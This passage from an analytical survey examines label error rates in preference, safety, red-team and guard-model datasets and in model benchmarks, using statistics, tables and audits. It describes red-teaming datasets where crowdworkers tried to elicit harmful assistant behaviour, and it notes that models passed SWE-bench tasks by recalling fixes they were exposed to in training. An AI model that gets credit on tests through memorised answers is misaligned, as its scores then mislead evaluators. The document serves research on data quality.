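To find out why labels looked suspect, Yeh and colleagues read the explanations that their three rereaders had written and sorted the problems into six sources. They did this for pairs where all eight models and most rereaders opposed the label, for pairs that most rereaders called bad on both sides, and for pairs on which the rereaders disagreed with each other:

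| Source | Models and rereaders oppose the label | Both responses bad | Rereaders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one example of mislabelling, from a conversation about dates, the user liked the idea of board games and asked for other recommendations. The annotator chose a response that offered to help invent a custom game over one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together. Some cases in this category are less clear. When a user asked how to organise a funeral for a friend's relative, the annotator chose a response that said to contact a funeral provider over one that said to ask the friend first. Yeh and colleagues count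 this as a mistake because the rejected response is more considerate, but someone who wanted a direct answer might prefer the chosen one.

Their example of a subjective question is a request for more things to do in San Diego. The chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one suggests shopping and craft beer, so the better answer depends on the visitor. The label is arguably still wrong, because the assistant had recommended the zoo earlier in the conversation.

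Annotators can disagree because they use different criteria. In one conversation, a user says thanks after getting a pizza recipe. One response offers more recipes, and the other just tells the user to enjoy the pizza. Annotators who value engagement will choose the first, and those who value brevity will choose the second. Annotators can also apply the same criterion with different thresholds. In another conversation, a user asks for help making a fake identity online, and the chosen response explains how to change the details of a Google account. Some people who reread the conversation saw no harm in that, while others thought both responses were harmful.

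In the remaining cases, both responses were bad. Both might give usable advice on cheating in an exam, or both might ignore the question and, for instance, discuss TV shows. The original annotators had no way to reject both, so their choice may be nearly arbitrary.

Only mislabelling is clearly an error by the standard of choosing the better response. If 64% of the pairs that all eight models opposed were mislabelled, these mistakes would make up 4.6% of the dataset. The true share from this group is lower, because the 64% applies only to pairs where the rereaders also opposed the label. The pairs with split votes must contain further mistakes, which Yeh and colleagues did not count.

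### HelpSteer and the effect of filtering

NVIDIA tried to get better labels for its HelpSteer datasets by spending more on them. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators graded 37,120 responses, with one annotator per response and at least two human reviews of each annotation. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three grading each response.

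The helpfulness grades initially had a weighted kappa of only 0.465. This measure of agreement penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest grades for each response, which raised kappa to 0.706. They then dropped pairs in which the remaining grades for either response differed by more than two points, which raised it to 0.791. By then they had discarded about half of all the annotations.

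*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and professional experience for code. Weighted kappa was 0.890, but this measures agreement after filtering. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the team kept the three scores that were closest together. If five annotators gave −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the team would keep the first three, round their average to −2 and record a firm preference for the first response with near-perfect agreement, although two of the five preferred the second.

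Filtering greatly raises kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for about 12,000 HelpSteer2 preference pairs with three to five annotators each. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered version of 9,125 pairs. Kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators took opposite sides on about 39% of these pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

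Filtering removes careless errors because they usually differ from other annotators' labels. It also removes honest minority views, and it cannot remove a mistake that most annotators share. The contradictory grades that Song and colleagues found in HelpSteer2 remained after this filtering. They suggest that graders reward invented facts in fluent, well-formatted responses.

### Do AI labels err less?

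According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), several language models produced four responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4, rather than human annotators, scored them for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. In the widely used paired version, the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. About a third of the pairs therefore compare the best response with the second best, and GPT-4 may have given the two almost the same score.

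Labels from GPT-4 can be no better than its judgement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues put its accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a test made of pairs with a known better response, and note that it tends to favour its own writing. A leaderboard reproduced by Wang, Dong and colleagues gives one version of GPT-4 a score of 74.3% on RewardBench's hardest chat questions. That score may be too high, because RewardBench used GPT-4 to decide some of the correct answers in that category. GPT-4's 14% error rate on RewardBench is not directly comparable with the quarter often quoted for HH-RLHF, because the two figures come from different pairs and different standards.

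*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports how often a reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in five public preference datasets. The share was between 70% and 80% for UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, for HelpSteer, which has human grades, and for two general-purpose collections, TuluDPO and ORPO. It was higher for a set of programming pairs, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to see. By this measure, GPT-4's labels were no more reliable than human ones. The remaining 20% to 30% includes near-ties and mistakes by the reward model, so it is not an error rate. HelpSteer has an additional source of error because its pairs come from comparing average scores, and no annotator chose between the two responses.

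Close comparisons are a problem for both human and GPT-4 labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* tested a small classifier that predicts preferences from a language model's internal activity. On both HH-RLHF, which people labeled, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, the classifier's mistakes clustered in pairs of similar length, which the paper describes as the most subjective. Alternatively, length may predict the label in the other pairs, making them easier to classify.

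The best evidence in favour of AI labels comes from ratings of single responses. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five ratings per response. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the average human rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual workers did with the average of their colleagues (0.32). When the researchers read the cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. Its ratings evidently contained less random variation than any one worker's, though the crowdworkers' average can itself be wrong.

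AI labels are more consistent than human ones, but whether they are less often wrong depends on whom they replace. GPT-4 may well make fewer errors than a hurried crowdworker, but it has not been shown to make fewer than a trained specialist. The question remains open for newer AI judges. In the audit by Song and colleagues, Gemini agreed with itself far more than with the other two judges.

Consistent errors are also harder to remove. If three people each err independently on 25% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on about 16%, and a vote among five is wrong on about 10%. An LLM judge that always mislabels the same 14% of pairs will still be wrong on all of them after five votes.

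## How many labels are wrong in red-team and safety datasets?

Published error rates for safety labels run from about 2% to 21%. In safety data, unlike most preference data, a label may describe a prompt, a response, a whole conversation, or a comparison between two responses. Developers often use one kind of label as if it were another, and many of the resulting "errors" are labels that correctly answered the question annotators were originally asked.

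### An audit of eleven datasets

Zhu and colleagues published the first broad audit of safety labels at ICLR 2024. Seven of the eleven datasets they audited came from Civil Comments, one for each category of offensive comment. The other four were BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-team dataset.

Their nearest-neighbour method changed 6.16% of labels on average. In Civil Comments the share ran from 2.22% for obscenity to 5.74% for attacks on someone's identity. Here are the results for toxicity and the four conversation datasets, with the mislabelling rates that the method estimated before cleaning:

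| Dataset | Labels changed | Safe texts labelled unsafe (estimate) | Unsafe texts labelled safe (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.82% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Anthropic red-team | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

The estimated error rates are much higher than the share of labels changed. For BeaverTails, they imply that about 13% of labels are wrong, while Zhu and colleagues, who describe their cleaning as conservative, changed 7%. The toxicity estimates cannot hold for the whole dataset, though. If annotators had labeled 29.7% of the harmless comments toxic, and an even larger share of the toxic ones, at least 29.7% of all comments would be labeled toxic, but only about 14% are.

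People checked only the toxicity labels. In-house annotators reread 1,000 comments whose labels the method had flagged and 1,000 random comments whose labels it had not flagged. They found 415 errors in the first group and 189 in the second. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method detects 69% of errors (415 of 604), but half the comments in this sample were flagged, compared with only about 5% in the full dataset. When the two groups are weighted by their real sizes, about 20% of all toxicity labels are wrong by the annotators' standard, and the method finds about one error in ten.

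The annotators sided with the original label on 585 of the 1,000 flagged comments, so most of the method's changes were also wrong by that standard. The method proposed changing 903 labels from non-toxic to toxic, and the annotators agreed with 342 of those changes. They agreed with 73 of the 97 changes in the other direction. Part of the disagreement may come from the threshold for toxicity. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic once roughly three in ten of Jigsaw's annotators had called it toxic, so a comment that most people found acceptable could still be correctly labelled toxic under this rule.

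Cleaning the labels nevertheless improved the classifiers they trained on the data. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original and the cleaned labels, then tested both versions on items where the two sets of labels agreed. BERT's accuracy rose most on the harmlessness data, from 48% to 63%. It also rose from 91.6% to 92.1% on BeaverTails, from 90.2% to 91.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 82.1% to 82.9% on the red-team data. This test leaves out every item whose label the method changed, so it can't show whether the changes were right.

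Zhu and colleagues' test on the comments that the in-house annotators had reread is more informative. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments a classifier finds with the share of its toxic verdicts that are correct. Training on the cleaned data raised F1 from 47% to 54% for BERT and from 41% to 55% for GPT-2. The classifiers probably improved, even though most of the label changes were for the worse, because the cleaned data had many more toxic labels. This led them to call more comments toxic and miss fewer of the ones that were.

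### Agreement between safety annotators

For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers checked each exchange (one prompt and one response) against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. An exchange counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

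| Judgement | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 10% |
| Which response is more helpful | 62.39% | 25% |
| Which response is more harmless | 60.91% | 27% |

The last column is calculated with the agreement formula, which assumes one right answer per item, by treating each ranking as a series of two-way choices. If two workers disagree only because they have different thresholds for what is unsafe, the formula still counts one of them as wrong.

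Harmlessness rankings had the lowest agreement, even though workers saw each response's safety label before ranking and had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. The disagreements were therefore probably about pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, since those responses may have differed little. The rule also means that one wrong label can cause several ranking mistakes, because an unsafe response labelled "safe" must rank above every response labelled unsafe unless a worker notices the mistake and flags it for the research team.

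The full BeaverTails dataset has 333,963 safety labels for only 99,734 distinct exchanges, because an average of 3.34 workers labelled each one. If three workers each err independently on 10% of exchanges, their majority vote is wrong on about 3%, but a developer who trains on the individual labels still has a 10% error rate. The repetition also affects the audit by Zhu and colleagues, who used more than 300,000 BeaverTails conversations. The nearest neighbour of an exchange was probably often the same exchange labelled by another worker, which would explain why their estimate of 13% is close to the one based on agreement between workers.

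#### Anthropic's red-team data

Agreement on Anthropic's red-team dataset was lower, at least by the researchers' description. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers hold 38,961 conversations in which they tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. After each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what counted as "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective to define.

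Three reviewers later rated 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa for the attacker and the reviewers together was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement". But if about a third of the attacks succeeded, a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%, close to the figure for BeaverTails.

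Agreement between reviewers would not have revealed every problem. The researchers were unsure whether their workers knew enough chemistry to tell if instructions for making methamphetamine were dangerous or nonsense, and reviewers without that knowledge could all make the same mistake. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the ratings mostly reflect the standards of a small group.

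The rating measures how successful the attacker thought the attack was, not how harmful the response was. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, gives an example in which a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail and a small model replies with muddled steps involving a can of gasoline. The attacker rated the conversation 1, which Liu reads as "rarely harmful" and calls an annotation error. The rating is probably wrong as a safety label, because the model tried to help, but it may be right as a measure of the attack's success, because the instructions were so poor.

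Turning the five ratings into two classes requires a cutoff. Ganguli and colleagues counted a 2 as a failed attack when they measured agreement, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted it as a harmful conversation. A conversation rated 2 can therefore get either label even if nobody has made a mistake.

Two newer projects report better agreement. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, and annotators disagreed about harmful content in 2.5% to 4.7% of cases. The perfect scores were for spotting refusals, which software had already flagged for the annotators to confirm. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators use a written safety policy from the industry group MLCommons to label responses to nine kinds of attack, and their kappa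 was 0.786. Written guidelines probably explain some of the improvement over 2022, but the responses also differed and may have been easier to judge.

### Relative labels used as absolute ones

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted to train models with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. It classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 pairs (11.8%) met the requirement, and Kumar and colleagues released these as a new dataset called PiKacHHU.

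They describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted". For a label to be inverted, the chosen response has to be unsafe and the rejected one safe. But GPT-4o-mini found only 2.1% of the rejected responses in PKU-SafeRLHF safe, so no more than 2.1% of the pairs can be inverted. Subtracting the pairs they kept from their other totals gives the full breakdown:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
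|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

According to this judge, 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 1.8% of the HH-RLHF pairs are inverted. Nearly all the discarded pairs had two safe responses or two unsafe ones. PKU-SafeRLHF annotators only had to pick the safer response, so their labels for these pairs can still be correct.

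Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to hide a license plate to get free gas. The chosen response is a confused remark about putting the plate in the trunk, and the rejected one is "Well, is there anything that would actually help?" That label looks reversed, or at least arbitrary, but judging by the totals, such cases seem rare.

Their account of HH-RLHF is also only partly right. They write that "rejected" means less helpful, not less safe. This is true of the helpfulness part, but in the harmlessness part annotators picked out the more harmful response. In their example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. An annotator judging friendliness could reasonably make that choice, and the chosen response doesn't give an address, but the label would be a bad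 one for teaching a model when to refuse.

Treating relative labels as absolute ones creates errors at a predictable rate. If a developer splits each pair and labels the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe, every pair with two safe or two unsafe responses yields exactly one wrong label, however careful the annotators were. Given the breakdown above, about 47% of the labels from single-turn HH-RLHF would be wrong. Zhu and colleagues prepared the harmlessness data this way, and their method estimated that about half of the labels were wrong, no better than chance. They recognised splitting as the main cause. The 15% in their results therefore doesn't reliably measure how often Anthropic's annotators made mistakes.

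PKU-SafeRLHF also has a separate safety label for each response, so a developer who needs safe examples can use those labels instead of guessing from the comparison. Zhu and colleagues audited these per-response labels.

#### How reliable was the judge?

Two members of the team labelled 200 other responses, 100 that GPT-4o-mini had labelled safe and 100 that it had labelled unsafe, without seeing its labels. Their labels matched the model's on 93% of the responses. They disagreed with 13 of its "safe" labels and 1 of its "unsafe" labels. If GPT-4o-mini erred in the same way on the preference pairs, the 82.2% for PKU-SafeRLHF is not too high, but the 87.2% for HH-RLHF probably is.

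Agreement with the human labels also depends on which model is the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 matched them on only 82% of the same 200 responses, although it is much newer than GPT-4o-mini. It may have applied the rules more strictly or more leniently than the two people did.

Kumar and colleagues also built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails by matching responses that workers had labelled safe with ones they had labelled unsafe. After DPO training, Llama 3 8B ranked only 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs correctly, compared with 89% for PiKacHHU. The researchers suggest that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. Building pairs this way multiplies errors, because one mislabelled response affects every pair that contains it. But PiKacHHU also had an advantage because a single consistent judge had checked each of its pairs, which probably removed the hard cases along with the wrong labels.

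#### How Llama 2's developers sorted their pairs

Meta avoided the confusion when it collected safety data for Llama 2 in 2023. Its annotators chose the better response and also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs in the safety dataset, only the preferred response was safe. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%.

Meta left out any pair in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it expected people to find the safer response better too. This rule removes labelling mistakes, but it also removes honest judgements that a safe response was useless, such as a refusal that ignored the question. Meta did not say how many pairs it dropped, so nobody can use the rule to estimate an error rate. It kept pairs with two unsafe responses, since a reward model can still learn from them which response is worse. The filter that Kumar and colleagues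 applied would have removed 82% of Meta's safety data.

### Labels for prompts, responses and conversations

A harmful prompt can have a harmless response. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine and the model declines and suggests a helpline, the prompt should be labeled "unsafe" and the response "safe". Ji and colleagues had workers judge the exchange as a whole, so an exchange is safe if the response removes the risk in a bad question. An annotator who reacts to the question instead will mark the exchange unsafe, as probably happened with the BeaverTails exchange about hacking Amazon for free books.

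Anthropic's red-team data and BeaverTails share many questions because Ji and colleagues took prompts from the openings of the red-team conversations and generated new responses to them. A question can therefore have a high success rating in the red-team data, where the model eventually complied, and a safe label in BeaverTails, where another model refused. Copying a label from one dataset to the other would then produce an error even if both original labels were correct.

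Splitting conversations causes a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues divided each red-team conversation into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange labeled "harmful", a user says they need help coming up with a plan, and the assistant asks what kind of help they need. Their method changed the label to "harmless". The exchange looks like the opening of a conversation that became harmful later. If so, the attacker had rated the conversation correctly, and the researchers introduced the error by splitting it. Some of the 12.36% of labels they changed in this dataset must be errors of this kind.

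Harm can also start partway through a response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a training set in which 51.2% of the unsafe responses open with something harmless, such as a caveat or a refusal, before the harmful content. Annotators who read only the first few lines would label these responses safe, and they would probably agree with each other.

### Training data for guard models

A guard model is a classifier that checks a chatbot's prompts or responses and blocks the unsafe ones. Developers usually train it on a mixture of public safety datasets, each with its own categories and rules. Several teams in 2025 and 2026 relabelled such mixtures before using them.

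*Protect* (2025), which presents a guard system for businesses, reports that a "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from "fail" to "pass" on a safety check. *Protect* treats these changes as corrections, but a teacher that was simply more lenient than the original annotators would have produced the same pattern. The 21% is therefore the rate at which one model disagreed with the original labels, and it is an error rate only if the model's labels were correct.

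In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gathered 32,460 items from nine datasets, including 4,425 from BeaverTails, and had three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic label each one from scratch. The models agreed completely on 20,133 items, and the other 12,327 (38%) went to human annotators. That 38% isn't an error rate, because the models had to agree on which of 15 categories an item violated as well as on whether it was safe. More than a third of the unsafe items fell into several categories, so all three models could consider an item unsafe and still disagree about its categories.

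Mo and colleagues call the result human-annotated, but people did not review the 62% of items on which the three models agreed, so any mistake that all three made remains in the dataset. The relabeling also changed the criteria for a correct label. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, matched 70% of the new labels as released and 88% after training on a portion of the data. Some of its original "errors" were probably correct under the rules Meta trained it to apply.

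*DT-Guard* (2026) uses a similar shortcut on a larger scale, starting with 1.9 million samples. It has a language model label each sample, keeps the sample without further checks if that label matches the original, and sends mismatches to repeated voting and expert review. It also adds a "borderline" label so that annotators and models don't have to force doubtful cases into "safe" or "unsafe". The final dataset labels prompts and responses separately, which prevents the mix-ups described above.

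Datasets labelled by software also contain errors. *SafeLens* (2026) shows examples from SafeWatch, a training set for guard models that screen video. One video is labelled safe despite making unverified medical claims, and another is labelled as sexual content although it contains none. The *SafeLens* team removed examples that seemed to harm training, accepting that this would also discard some correct labels. The paper gives no overall error rate.

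*HaloGuard 2.0* was more careful about what counted as a mistake. It collected 3,107 cases from six benchmarks and its own development data in which an early version of its guard model disagreed with the label, and judged each against written rules. The model was at fault in 66.6% of the cases and the label in 19.4%, with some cases counted under more than one cause. Policy disagreements, in which the source dataset drew the boundary between safe and unsafe differently, were counted separately from wrong labels.

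The 19.4% is a share of the model's apparent mistakes. The errors found are a far smaller share of all labels, unless the model disagreed with most of them. If it disagreed with 10% of the labels, for example, the team would have found errors in about 2% of the data. They would still have missed every wrong label that the model reproduced.

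## How many answers are wrong in the benchmarks that score models?

Audits from 2026 found flaws in at least 13% to 60% of the questions in eight physics and coding benchmarks, and flagged 4% to 10% of the items in benchmarks for reward models. Developers use these fixed sets of questions to score models, so when a label is wrong, every model that gives the better answer loses a point. In training, thousands of other labels can partly outweigh a wrong one.

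### What a wrong label does to a score

In a pairwise test, a model picks the better of two responses and scores a point if its choice matches the label. Let a be the model's true accuracy and ε the flip rate. The model scores when it and the label are both right, with probability a(1 − ε), and also when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)ε. Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = ε + a(1 − 2ε)

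If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 85%. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 78% and 71%, so the measured gap between them is seven points instead of ten.

The same error rate matters more as models improve, because correct answers make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent mistakes that are really correct answers |
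|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 21% |
| 80% | 71% | 41% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 99% | 84% | 95% |

Most of the failures of the weakest model in the table are real mistakes, but nearly all of the strongest model's failures are due to label errors.

On free-response questions, measured accuracy is close to a(1 − ε), where a is the model's true accuracy and ε is the fraction of answers in the key that are wrong, because a model's wrong answer will rarely match the key's wrong answer.

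Random flips don't change the expected ranking of models, because the formula gives a more accurate model a higher score whenever ε is below 50%. But they make the ranking harder to establish by narrowing the gaps between scores. Detecting a seven-point gap takes about twice as many questions as detecting a ten-point gap.

Label errors can change rankings when models behave differently on the mislabelled items. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels. Model A is right on 90% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled pairs, so it matches 765 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, and scores 78%. Model B shares the annotators' bias. It is right on 88% of the correctly labelled pairs but only 40% of the mislabelled ones, so it matches 748 correct labels and 90 wrong ones, and scores 83.8%. Model B therefore ranks above Model A, although its true accuracy is 80.8% and Model A's is 90%.

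### Questions with one correct answer

In a 2021 audit of ten image, text and audio test sets, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that label errors could affect which model ranked higher. Gema and colleagues later found the same for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026).

Wrong answers in a test can also hide real failures, because developers come to blame the last few mistakes on the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and found that the leading models of the time still got some primary-school word problems wrong. GSM8K, the best-known collection of such problems, now looks fairly clean. Land and Bikel's method flagged only five of about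 1,300 questions in a multiple-choice version of it.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Harder tests have more errors. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts check the questions, compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several models, and had their own reviewers make the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

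Those totals overstate the effect on scores because some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer. The models' results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points across all text questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text questions (9.95/38.0). Gemini 3 Pro's results give the same figure.

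Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task is to give the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but the original answer may be more accurate for real hardware.

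Seven models kept their order on the full test after the revision, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

#### Physics and coding tests

Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed six physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI hired software engineers to review two versions of SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs or add features in open-source software. It published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The last column of this table divides the flawed questions by the total, as if every unreviewed question were sound:

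| Test | Questions | Reviewed | Flawed | Minimum flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench (sample) | 100 | 56 | 13 | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 16% |
| UGPhysics (sample) | 100 | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| PRISM-Physics (sample) | 100 | 74 | 26 | 26% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 286 | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | 30% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

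Most of these reviews covered only questions that a strong model had failed or that software had flagged. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the reviewed problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but that rate can't be applied to the whole test. The same limit applies to *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test whose corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but received no credit for. Its documentation states that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured".

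The exceptions are CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where the physicists reviewed questions whether or not a model had failed them. They found flaws in 60% of the CMT-Benchmark questions and 38% of the CritPt questions they reviewed. Many flaws were missing assumptions. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and their answers differ by a factor of four.

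Ansari and colleagues also counted mistakes by graders, the programs that compare a model's answer with the key. Of 308 apparent model errors across the six tests, they attributed 194 to flawed questions or answers, 95 to graders and only 19 to the models. In one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the key was √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared their form and gave no credit.

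On HLE-Physics, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Part of that rise came from removing 86 questions that the model had failed in an earlier run, which would have raised its score even if the questions had been sound. CMT-Benchmark provides stronger evidence that errors in the benchmark had lowered the model's score, because the physicists repaired 29 questions, dropped only one, and kept the same grader. The model's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

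The corrections changed the order of the three main models on two of the six tests. Before the corrections, Gemini 3.1 Pro led PHYBench with 46.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. Afterwards, GPT-5.6-Sol led with 90.2%, followed by Gemini with 89.9% and Fable with 87.6%. Most of the errors on this test came from the grader, so the original ranking probably reflected how each model wrote its formulas. The new order is also unreliable, because the gaps are small and the audit removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

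#### When a flawed test rewards memory

SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned dataset. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In a second review, at least six engineers examined each problem. In 35.5% of the problems reviewed this time, the hidden tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description.

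If 82 of the 500 problems are practically unsolvable from their descriptions, a model with no earlier exposure to the fixes can score at most about 84%. The best published score, 80.9%, was below that limit, but GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. A model trained on the original fix can supply the function name that the tests require. Such errors favour models with more exposure to the answers, so they can change rankings.

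OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The best models passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests, which an incomplete fix could pass, explain some of these cases. The engineers chose this fault more often than any other for 9.4% of tasks. In the other cases, the models must have guessed or remembered requirements that the prompt left out.

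#### Corrections from the model being tested

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access. The team had first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but on checking found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

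The test is so small that each question is worth two points. Astra finished three problems ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, so wrong answer keys for the three problems only Astra solved would have erased its lead. Chandra and colleagues found the errors because they reread the answers of a model that was nearly always right. The same errors would have been much harder to spot among the 29 failures of the weakest model, GLM 5.3.

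### Benchmarks for reward models

The developers of RewardBench and its successors rarely had people compare every pair from scratch. Here is how they made the labels, and the share that Land and Bikel flagged as probably wrong, leaving out items on which nearly all models agreed:

| Test | Main sources of the labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing human preferences, hand-checked pairs, code tests | 86 of 2,126 (4%) |
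| RM-Bench | Good answers paired with altered ones, code tests, known maths answers | 596 of 9,102 (7%) |
| JudgeBench | Answer keys and tests from older benchmarks, rechecked by a language model | 21 of 241 (9%) |
| RewardBench 2 | LLM judges, rule-checking programs, majority votes, altered prompts | 139 of 1,373 (10%) |

To find suspect labels, Land and Bikel used item response theory, which exam designers use to study how test questions behave. They gave the tests to 114 models and described each item with a curve:

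P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) · σ(k(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and k is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the chance of matching the label by guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able model matches it. For a hard item with a correct label, d should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models become less likely to match it. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the curve with d = 0 fitted better.

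GPT-5.4 reviewed the labels using the judgements of several strong models. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items, which were about twenty times as numerous. By this classification, the method found about 700 mislabelled or subjective items across seven benchmarks and missed about 550. The method also can't distinguish a wrong label from a question on which the best models all make the same mistake, and a language model is a poor judge of such cases.

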